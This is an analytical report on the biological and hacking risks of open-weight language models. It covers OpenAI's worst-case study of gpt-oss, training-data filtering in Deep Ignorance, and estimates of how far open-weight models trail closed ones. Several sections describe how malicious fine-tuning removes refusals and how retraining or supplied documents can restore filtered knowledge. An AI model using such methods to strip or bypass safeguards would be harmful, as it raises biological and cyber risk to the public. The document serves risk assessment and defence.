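OpenAI tried to estimate that maximum for gpt-oss before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied a near-final snapshot of gpt-oss-120b to find out how it compared with models already available and how much more dangerous someone could make it.

The attacker they had in mind was a technically expert group with a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers carried out two kinds of malicious fine-tuning:

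- The first removed the model's refusals. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability.
- The second also tried to make the model as good as possible at biology, through further training on biology questions and on using a web browser.

The 47.1% refusal rate that gpt-oss-120B had on BioTIER therefore describes only the unmodified weights.

#### The biology tests and results

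The researchers used four main tests. One was a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge that experts rarely write down. In ProtocolQA, the model has to find errors in laboratory procedures, and in Gryphon Free Response it writes long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI built for the study, has questions about 52 procedures that experts had used and that aren't available online. SecureBio also ran four tests of its own, which it later used for GPT-5.5.

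For comparison, the researchers used a helpful-only version of o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They didn't fine-tune the open-weight models.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
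| ProtocolQA | 54% (80th percentile) | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | From 12 PhD experts | Lower | Significantly higher |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Varies by test | About the same | About 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

Gryphon Free Response shows most clearly why testing only the released version isn't enough. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, so its score doesn't measure its ability. After modification, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

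The modified model was much weaker at finding errors in procedures. It still scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, even though the researchers had created extra training material to address that weakness.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. This suggests that a group with far less money than the attacker they imagined could have made much of the same progress. Their more specialised training required expertise that a novice probably wouldn't have, but a novice could use the finished model if someone else published it.

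#### How the results affected the release

OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. It had two main reasons for thinking the release was acceptable.

One was the model's absolute ability. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, and the modified gpt-oss was generally no better than o3.

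This is reasonable evidence, but the safety margin may have been small. The modified model was about as good as o3 on SecureBio's tests, so its margin depended on how far o3 was below the threshold. OpenAI had also started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in July 2025, so the comparison with o3 doesn't show how close gpt-oss was to OpenAI's most capable system at the time.

A better-prepared group might also produce a more capable modified model, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data, used fairly simple tools, and didn't try to restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result is therefore a minimum for the worst case, despite the study's title.

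The other reason was marginal risk. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance what open-weight models could do.

The study probably errs on the side of caution here, because comparing a modified model with unmodified rivals can overstate what the release adds. Suppose a modified new model scores 55% and an unmodified rival scores 50%. The release seems to add 5 percentage points, but if the same modifications would have raised the rival to 54%, it adds only 1.

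A fair marginal comparison would put the same effort into modifying every model, which is expensive. If a study doesn't do this, readers should at least check whether the new model got more effort than the models it is compared with. If it did and still scored no higher, there is a strong case that it adds little beyond them.

All of this describes the models available in August 2025. It doesn't show what someone could do by modifying a much more capable open-weight model from 2026.

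### When small increases add up

Even a fair comparison has a problem if each developer compares its model only with the best open-weight model already available. Suppose that model scores 30% on a biology test, and developers consider any gain of less than 5 points insignificant. Then six new models come out, each scoring 4 points higher than the one before.

| Release | Score | Gain over previous release | Gain over original model |
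|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | | |
| First | 34% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 38% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 42% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Fourth | 46% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Fifth | 50% | 4 points | 20 points |
| Sixth | 54% | 4 points | 24 points |

Each developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, but together the releases raise the score by 24 points. In general, n releases that each add d points raise the total by n × d, but developers following their rule consider only d.

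Imprecise tests make this worse. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a 4-point gain could easily count as no clear difference. Six such gains in a row would be hard to dismiss as luck, but no single developer's comparison would show all six.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. An absolute threshold stops total risk from growing unnoticed if developers keep it fixed and test modified versions against it. Tse and colleagues also want developers to periodically review how much capabilities have increased across releases.

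One way to do this is to compare every release with the same starting point, such as the best open-weight model from a particular year. If developers in the example agreed to hold a review once the total gain passed 15 points, the fourth release would trigger the review.

#### Whether withholding one model helps

The fourth developer could fairly object that its model adds no more than the previous three did. If it withholds its model, which scores 46%, people can still download one that scores 42%. If another company publishes an equally capable model two months later, withholding the first one delays the increase by only two months. Meanwhile, researchers and businesses go without a useful model they could have studied, adapted and run on their own computers.

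This is a good argument when other available models are equally capable at biology after similar modification, and are no harder to obtain and run. In that case, it's difficult to see what withholding one more model would achieve.

The argument that equally capable open-weight models already exist is much weaker for a developer whose model would be ahead of the others. Some developer has to be first to reach each new level of capability, and it can't point to an existing equal. Other developers can also study and build on published weights, so a release may make the next increase in capability come sooner. OpenAI was partly in this position, since gpt-oss did significantly better than its open-weight rivals on TroubleshootingBench, even before modification.

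The argument also depends on what other developers do. If each developer publishes because it expects the others to, the full 24-point increase happens even if they would all have preferred to stop at 12. A shared threshold could prevent this, but a developer that followed it alone would mostly just give up its own release.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers who plan to publish weights could filter the most dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance*.

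They trained each model on about 550 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. For the filtered versions, software searched every document for a list of terms related to dual-use biology. The strongest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker filter used a second model during the final stage to keep some of the harmless documents that the search had flagged. They estimate that filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

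To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model couldn't compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

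#### What filtering resists

The researchers used about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text to try to restore the missing biology. The filtered models resisted tampering better than models with other safeguards in all but one comparison.

The filtered models also held up when the further training had nothing to do with biology. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the safeguards that the researchers had added to other models after training, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. Many people adapt open-weight models for innocent purposes, so a safeguard that survives retraining is useful even without a deliberate attack.

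O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that filtering makes a model permanently safe. The 10,000 steps of retraining they tested took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and anyone able to do that much could do more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable training material would be harder. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. It is uncertain how much protection this gives, because no one knows how much material an attacker would need.

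#### When the user supplies the information

The researchers tested the filtered models' main weakness with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding another safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents.

The researchers point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so a model might not add much. The long-form virology task in Zhang and colleagues' study, for which everyone had the key paper, fits this argument. But that was one small test, and a novice could still need a model's help to understand a paper or apply it to a different problem.

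A model with a search tool might also find documents for the user. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than non-experts do, so a model that knows little biology might search badly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

#### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in the same way.

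Casper and colleagues describe this as a case where filtering was ineffective, and suggest that the method's details matter. The two results are compatible because halving a dataset leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything their filter could find. Their comparison was also cleaner because they changed the data but kept the model's design the same, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many other ways.

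It is uncertain whether thorough filtering would work as well at the frontier. A larger model might learn more from the few relevant documents that a filter misses, and it is hard to find every such document in an enormous dataset. Filtering may also be less reliable for specialised biological models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model and found that further training partly recovered the excluded knowledge.

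### What open-weight developers have published

OpenAI's study was unusual. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different organisation, as of October 2025. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported a test of what the model could do after deliberate modification. The other nine families included Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5.

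Six of the ten described some effort to make the training data safer, though two of those descriptions were no longer than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist modification. Casper and colleagues stress that a developer may have done this work without reporting it, so their survey measures disclosure and can't show which models are safest.

It also can't show what developers published in 2026. Beam, one of that year's models, has public results for SecureBio's four biology tests, BioTIER, and the small planning trial with novices. At least one of its biology scores is for a version that could still refuse, so a modified Beam might score higher.

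Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI has an interest in this account because it co-wrote the framework that presents its release as an example. Staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still fix them, but the account includes no biology scores, so outsiders can't use it to judge what the model could do.

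The 2025 survey doesn't show whether other open-weight developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot AI, published biological tests for their 2026 models. That has to be checked in each model's own documentation.

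## Measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones

A closed product's safeguards can keep an ability from the public only until an open-weight model matches it. Published estimates of this lag range from about two to ten months, partly because researchers measure different abilities and partly because they calculate the lag in different ways.

### Two ways to calculate lag

The first method looks back in time. Take the open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between them:

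- lag = open-weight model's release date − date a closed model first reached its score

The second method starts with the gap in scores and divides it by the pace of progress:

- lag in months = 12 × (best closed score − open-weight score) / points closed models gain per year

If an open-weight model is 5 points behind and closed models gain 15 points a year, it is 4 months behind.

The first method assumes that two models with the same score have the same ability. It also depends on which closed models count. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts only publicly available ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If they did, counting only public models understates how long open-weight models took to match an ability after it first existed.

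The second method makes two assumptions that aren't quite true: that closed models improve steadily, and that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale.

The two methods can give very different lags because progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 50 in January, and a new one scores 60 in July. In September, someone releases an open-weight model that scores 51. The first method gives a lag of 2 months, because the July model was the first closed model to score at least 51. The second method gives more than 5 months, because the open-weight model is 9 points behind and closed models have been gaining 20 points a year. If the open-weight model had scored 50, the first method would have matched it to the January model and given a lag of 8 months.

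The measured lag also depends on which day we choose. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. Measuring only on release days therefore captures the lag at its smallest. If each new leading open-weight model arrives 2 months behind and leads for 4 months, the lag ranges from 2 to 6 months and averages 4.

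### Estimates for general ability

Epoch AI's estimates are the most quoted. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months, with a gap of about 7 points. Epoch's update, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points since January 2026.

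The estimated lag in months doesn't fit the 8-point gap very well. Epoch AI compares that gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. One company's releases are only a rough guide to the pace of progress, but even at 15 points a year, gaining 8 points would take more than six months.

Jumps between models and Epoch's rule for deciding when an open-weight model has caught up may each explain some of this. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the results to see how much they depend on chance. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* explains that an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of those samples. A model that is probably still a little worse can therefore pass. The newsletter also reports Epoch's caution that four months is probably an underestimate, because companies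 hold back their most capable models.

Raschka's figures, the most recent, use a fixed-scale index from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed ones with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so the lag depends a good deal on whether Chinese models count.

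Raschka's release-day figures show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026.

One earlier forecast shows the risk of extrapolating from a single index. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extrapolated the shrinking gap on another Artificial Analysis index to zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin gave this forecast little weight because the average lag across 18 separate tests had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka found a lag of three months.

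### Estimates for hacking

Government testers have measured the lag most carefully in hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

The shorter figure comes from 70 tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Every model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

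The longer figure comes from simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main example has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. UK AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

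The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges it similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). CAISI doesn't convert these matches into a lag, but the release dates give about 6 months overall and 4 months in hacking.

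CAISI combined its tests with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. On CAISI's published scale, a model 400 points better has ten times the odds, which raises a 50% chance to about 91%. The overall score uses 15 sets of tests and 35 models. Because the method gives each model a single ability score, it can't show that a model is level with closed models in mathematics but a year behind in biology.

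Matching an open-weight model to an older closed one can also hide how far ahead the newest closed models are. In April 2026, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. "Four months behind" is a fair description of GLM-5.2's level, but it doesn't mean open-weight models would match Mythos Preview four months after its release.

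The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models. The two institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) in July. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. In the 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models got past step 28. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, so an average can understate what a user who tries repeatedly might achieve.

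Epoch has a separate index for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Despite that lag, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

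### Five answers for one model

Enough groups have tested GLM-5.2 that we can see how much its estimated lag behind closed models depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) adds a fifth estimate, based on Artificial Analysis's general index.

| Source | What the tests cover | Closed model matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
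| UK AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Some of the spread in these estimates comes from which ability is tested. CAISI used the same method for both comparisons and found that GLM-5.2 trailed closed models by about two months less in hacking than overall. The lag may be longer for other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

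Even two measures of general ability disagree by almost three months, because they use different tests. Some tests can't separate the models, and an index with many of those will show a short lag. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 91.4%, Opus 4.8 at 90.9% and Mythos Preview at 92.9%, each with a margin of about 2 points. But on PortBench, where models rewrite software in another programming language, the same three scored 41.7%, 60.7% and 80.1%.

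Replacing old tests is only a partial solution. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that each test suits models from a particular era, so one set shouldn't be used for all models. Older tests become too easy for new models, and new tests are so hard for old models that the ranking near the bottom is mostly noise, as yaroslavvb notes.

Open-weight models tend to trail closed ones by more on long tasks than on short questions, at least in UK AISI's results. The institute can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. Which explanation is right matters for biology, where someone may need help over weeks rather than one good answer.

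Scores also depend on testing conditions. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when CAISI didn't use a prompt that Z.ai recommends. UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of open-weight models, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 also has two official ExploitBench scores, 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint assessment.

If scores rise 12 points a year, an error of just 3 points changes the estimated lag by 3 months. The first method has a different weakness, because it can only measure the lag from the release date of some closed model. If a slightly lower score changes the match from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.5, the lag jumps from 4 months to nearly 7.

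### Contamination and distillation

Some open-weight models may do better on tests than in practice. One possible reason is contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data. The model then gets credit for remembering the answers, and the lag looks shorter than it is.

Private tests are a good way to check the gap measured on public ones. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared separate collections of public and private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. On that basis, a lag of four months on public tests could be closer to eight.

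That correction may be too large. People who run private tests don't want the questions to leak, so they often use outside companies that host open-weight models and promise not to keep any data. Some of these companies may run a worse version of the model, which would make the lag look longer than it is. CAISI avoided the problem by running the weights on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

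Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is harder to interpret. It can be a cheap way to copy some of the other model's abilities. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Kimi K3 is partly distilled from Claude, probably does better on tests than in practice, and was at least four months behind, more likely six.

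The measured lag is shorter than the true one if distillation only teaches a model to do well on familiar kinds of question. If distillation transfers real ability, the short lag is accurate, and it matters as much for biological risk as it would if independent research had produced it.

Distillation may work less well for dangerous biology than for coding. A developer can only copy answers that the closed model gives, and the strictest closed products refuse most dangerous biology questions. Outsiders also can't distil a model that its developer hasn't made available. This is a reason to expect a longer lag in the most sensitive parts of biology than in general ability, but no one seems to have tested it. The argument applies much less to routine laboratory methods, which closed models usually explain freely.

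### What people have measured in biology

No published estimate of the lag in biology appears to include both scores and a correction for refusals, but several partial substitutes exist.

The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a Next Web article that relies on a TechCrunch report, describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas. This is the most direct public claim about biology, but it is secondhand, and the article doesn't give scores or name the biology tests.

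Even the phrase "a few months behind GPT-5.5" can mean two things. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June. If the phrase means that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5, the lag was about two months. If it means that GLM-5.2 matched the closed models available a few months before GPT-5.5, the lag was those few months plus about two more.

CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and how much detail it gave, without checking whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models, but a model could get the same result by confidently giving bad advice. The result is therefore a finding about safeguards and doesn't help measure the capability gap between open-weight and closed models.

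SecureBio's public dashboard is more promising. It covers more than three years of models from nine companies, all tested in identical configurations, according to SecureBio. Its Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch's general index. SecureBio gave no figure for lag when it announced the dashboard, but anyone can estimate it by finding the first closed model to reach the best open-weight model's index score and comparing their release dates.

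OpenAI's comparison of the modified gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3 gives a rough estimate of the lag in 2025. The two scored about the same on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so the lag on those tests was about four months. It was longer on the three tests where o3 was ahead.

Refusals barely affect this comparison, so it is less confounded than most. But it covers only one pair of models, both from OpenAI, which may have known how to make an open-weight model catch up quickly.

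Writers on biosecurity often use a general figure instead. In its post introducing BioTIER, SecureBio says closed models lead open-weight ones by "around 4 months" and concludes that strict safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. That conclusion may well be right, but the post gives no biology measurement for the four months, which is the same as Epoch's general estimate. UK AISI explicitly warns against using its hacking results to draw conclusions about other abilities.

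The lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the general lag. Thorough filtering of an open-weight model's training data would lengthen it. The IKEA result suggests that open-weight models are also weaker with images, which would matter on the Virology Capabilities Test and might lengthen the lag further. But closed developers may also filter their data or limit their models' biology abilities, which would shorten it.

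### How refusals can shrink the lag

Biology scores need one more correction, because closed models often refuse more questions than open-weight ones. Suppose a closed model would score 60 if it answered everything, but refusals lower its score to 50. An open-weight model that refuses nothing scores 48. If closed models gain 12 points a year, the open-weight model seems to be 2 months behind when it's 12.

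More generally:

- measured gap = true gap − points the closed model loses to refusals + points the open-weight model loses to refusals

If both models lose the same number of points, the measured gap between them is still correct. If the open-weight model loses more, it seems further behind than it is. For example, a lag calculated from the released gpt-oss's score of zero on Gryphon Free Response would have been meaningless.

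A loss of 10 points isn't far-fetched, since the treatment of refusals changed GPT-5.2 Pro's score on World Class Biology by about that much.

Matching by date doesn't avoid the problem. For example, a closed model released in January might score 44 because of refusals, when it would otherwise have scored 50. Another closed model, released in May, scores 52, and an open-weight model released in July scores 48. The first closed model to score at least 48 is the one from May, so the lag appears to be 2 months. Without refusals, it would have been the January model, and the lag would have been 6 months.

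Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. If a tester had counted every refusal as a failure, GLM-5.2 could easily have scored higher than a more capable model.

CAISI reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. For its ability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer filters off, but the models could still refuse. It also didn't test any model retrained to stop refusing. CAISI may therefore have slightly overstated how well GLM-5.2 compares with older closed models, though probably not by much in mathematics or ordinary coding.

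Refusals matter when measuring what help people can get today. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos says that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". If a closed product refuses to help someone, they may get more help from an open-weight model that is a year behind in capability. But the 2-month gap in the first example is not evidence that open-weight models have nearly caught up in ability.

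The best way to compare ability is to give a helpful-only closed model and a modified open-weight model the same questions and tools. Outsiders can rarely arrange that, but they can calculate the lag twice, once counting the closed model's refusals as wrong answers and once counting them as correct.

GPT-5.4's score on World Class Biology had a lower bound of 48% and an upper bound of 64%. A hypothetical open-weight model that answered every question and scored 45% would be between 3 and 19 points behind. If scores rise 12 points a year, its lag could be between 3 and 19 months.

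## Dating public availability and judging what it adds to risk

Officials can plan more easily around a date than around the news that open-weight models are four months behind. The date might be the month when an open-weight model will probably match a particular closed one, but officials also need to know what the estimate assumes. Calculating the date only requires adding a lag to a starting date, but it's easy to choose the wrong lag or starting date.

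### From a lag to a date

The calculation has four parts:

- availability date = start date + lag + weights delay + access delay

The start date is when a closed model showed the ability. The lag should be a range because published estimates disagree so much. The weights delay is the time between an open-weight model's launch and the publication of its weights. The access delay is the further time before the people we're worried about can run the model.

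The start date should be the closed model's release date, not the publication date of a study that tested it. Companies have models for some time before selling them, so the lag has to be measured from the same kind of date as the start. For example, if a closed model exists inside a company in January and goes on sale in March, and an open-weight model matches it in July, the lag is 6 months from the model's first existence or 4 months from its public release. Adding 4 months to January gives May, which is 2 months too early. Most published lags count from public release, so that is usually the right start date.

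A model that never goes on general sale has no public availability date. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, although *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) mentions reports of unauthorised access within days. We can start from the date of the restricted release instead, but the estimate will be rougher. It will probably also be too early, because rival developers can't learn much from a model they can't use.

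The delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights is easy to count twice. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Raschka's lags end on the day the weights came out, so they already include those 12 days. The delay needs to be added only to lags that end at the launch.

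The access delay depends on the user's hardware and skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Even at 4 bits per parameter, the full set takes up 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. A well-funded laboratory could run the model almost at once. Someone with one home computer has to rent machines, use a company that hosts the model, or wait for a smaller model that is as good. People who lack the skill to modify the model face a similar delay, which ends for many of them when a more expert team publishes a modified copy.

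It's therefore better to give separate dates for different groups than to look for a single day when an ability becomes "public".

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Active Site's trial of novices ended in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. If open-weight models lag by three to four months, ones with similar general ability to the models in the trial existed by November or December 2025, before the results came out. If the lag is ten months, they didn't arrive until June 2026, four months after publication. Open-weight models caught up before publication only if the lag is less than six months, the time between the end of the trial and its publication.

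August is the right start date only for the newest models in the trial. The volunteers did most of their work with older models such as o3, which OpenAI released in April.

| Start date | With a lag of 3 to 4 months | With a lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Release of o3, April 2025 | July to August 2025 | February 2026 |
| End of trial, August 2025 | November to December 2025 | June 2026 |

We can check the projection for o3 against a real model. The modified gpt-oss had roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's written biology tests by August 2025, the month the trial ended.

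Open-weight models about as capable as those in the trial probably existed before publication, and the trial's uncertain but fairly reassuring result probably applies to them too. The dates describe the models' ability, and the trial didn't show that this ability was dangerous, so it would be wrong to write that laboratory uplift became freely available in late 2025.

If a future trial takes longer to publish than open-weight models take to match the model it tested, people will already be able to download an equally capable model when the results appear.

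### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Three lags from the published estimates give three dates:

| Lag | Where the lag comes from | Projected date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Epoch AI's average for general ability in 2026 | January 2027 |
| 7 months | Top of UK AISI's recent range for hacking | April 2027 |
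| 10 months | Top of UK AISI's range for hacking in 2025 | July 2027 |

If open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 10 months in the relevant ability, and leading developers keep publishing their weights, a model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra will be free to download between January and July 2027.

None of the three lags comes from a biology test, so the date for biology could fall outside this range. The statement also doesn't establish whether a model at Astra's level gives novices dangerous help, because only an uplift study of such a model could show that.

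#### Open-weight releases since October 2026

In early December 2026, the earliest projected date was still a month away, but several new open-weight models provide an early check on the projections. DeepSeek updated its V4.1-Flash model on 17 October (The Straits Times, *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*). It scored 45 on Artificial Analysis's main index, clearly behind the best closed models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Tom's Hardware, *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever*).

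Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 62 days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi scored higher than Astra on several tests.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.7% | 58.2% | Moonshot |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 70% | 57.2% | Moonshot |
| Agents' Last Exam | 43.2% | 41.8% | Moonshot |
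| BenchCAD (computer-aided design) | 92.7% | 95.9% | Moonshot |
| Arena, building web pages | 1683 points | 1764 points | Votes by users |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that no one had independently checked the company's figures. The last row comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' work without knowing which model produced it. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese summary of Arena's rankings, gives the scores for late November. By the usual conversion, an 81-point gap means voters would prefer Kimi K3.1 Pro's work to Astra's about 39% of the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is therefore closer to Astra than the gap may suggest, but it doesn't appear to have overtaken it.

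Raschka's 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is independent evidence on general ability. The closed model it matched was Claude Fable 5.1, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese summary of his work. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September, two days before Astra's rollout began. The comparison shows an open-weight model matching one of Astra's close contemporaries within about two months, though it doesn't include Astra itself.

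The autumn review from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, puts leading open models 2 to 5 months behind closed ones on some tests, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). If that lag applies to Astra, open models would catch up between November 2026 and February 2027, so January may be too late a date for coding and general knowledge. The new releases provide almost no check on the date for biology, because none of the tests in the table measures practical laboratory knowledge.

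OpenAI rolled out GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Riley, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, 2026). An open-weight model that matches the September version in January would therefore still be behind the newest closed model.

### What could break the projection

#### Developers who delay or stop releases

In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A similar delay would move Astra's earliest date from the beginning to the middle of January, a shift well within the uncertainty of any lag estimate.

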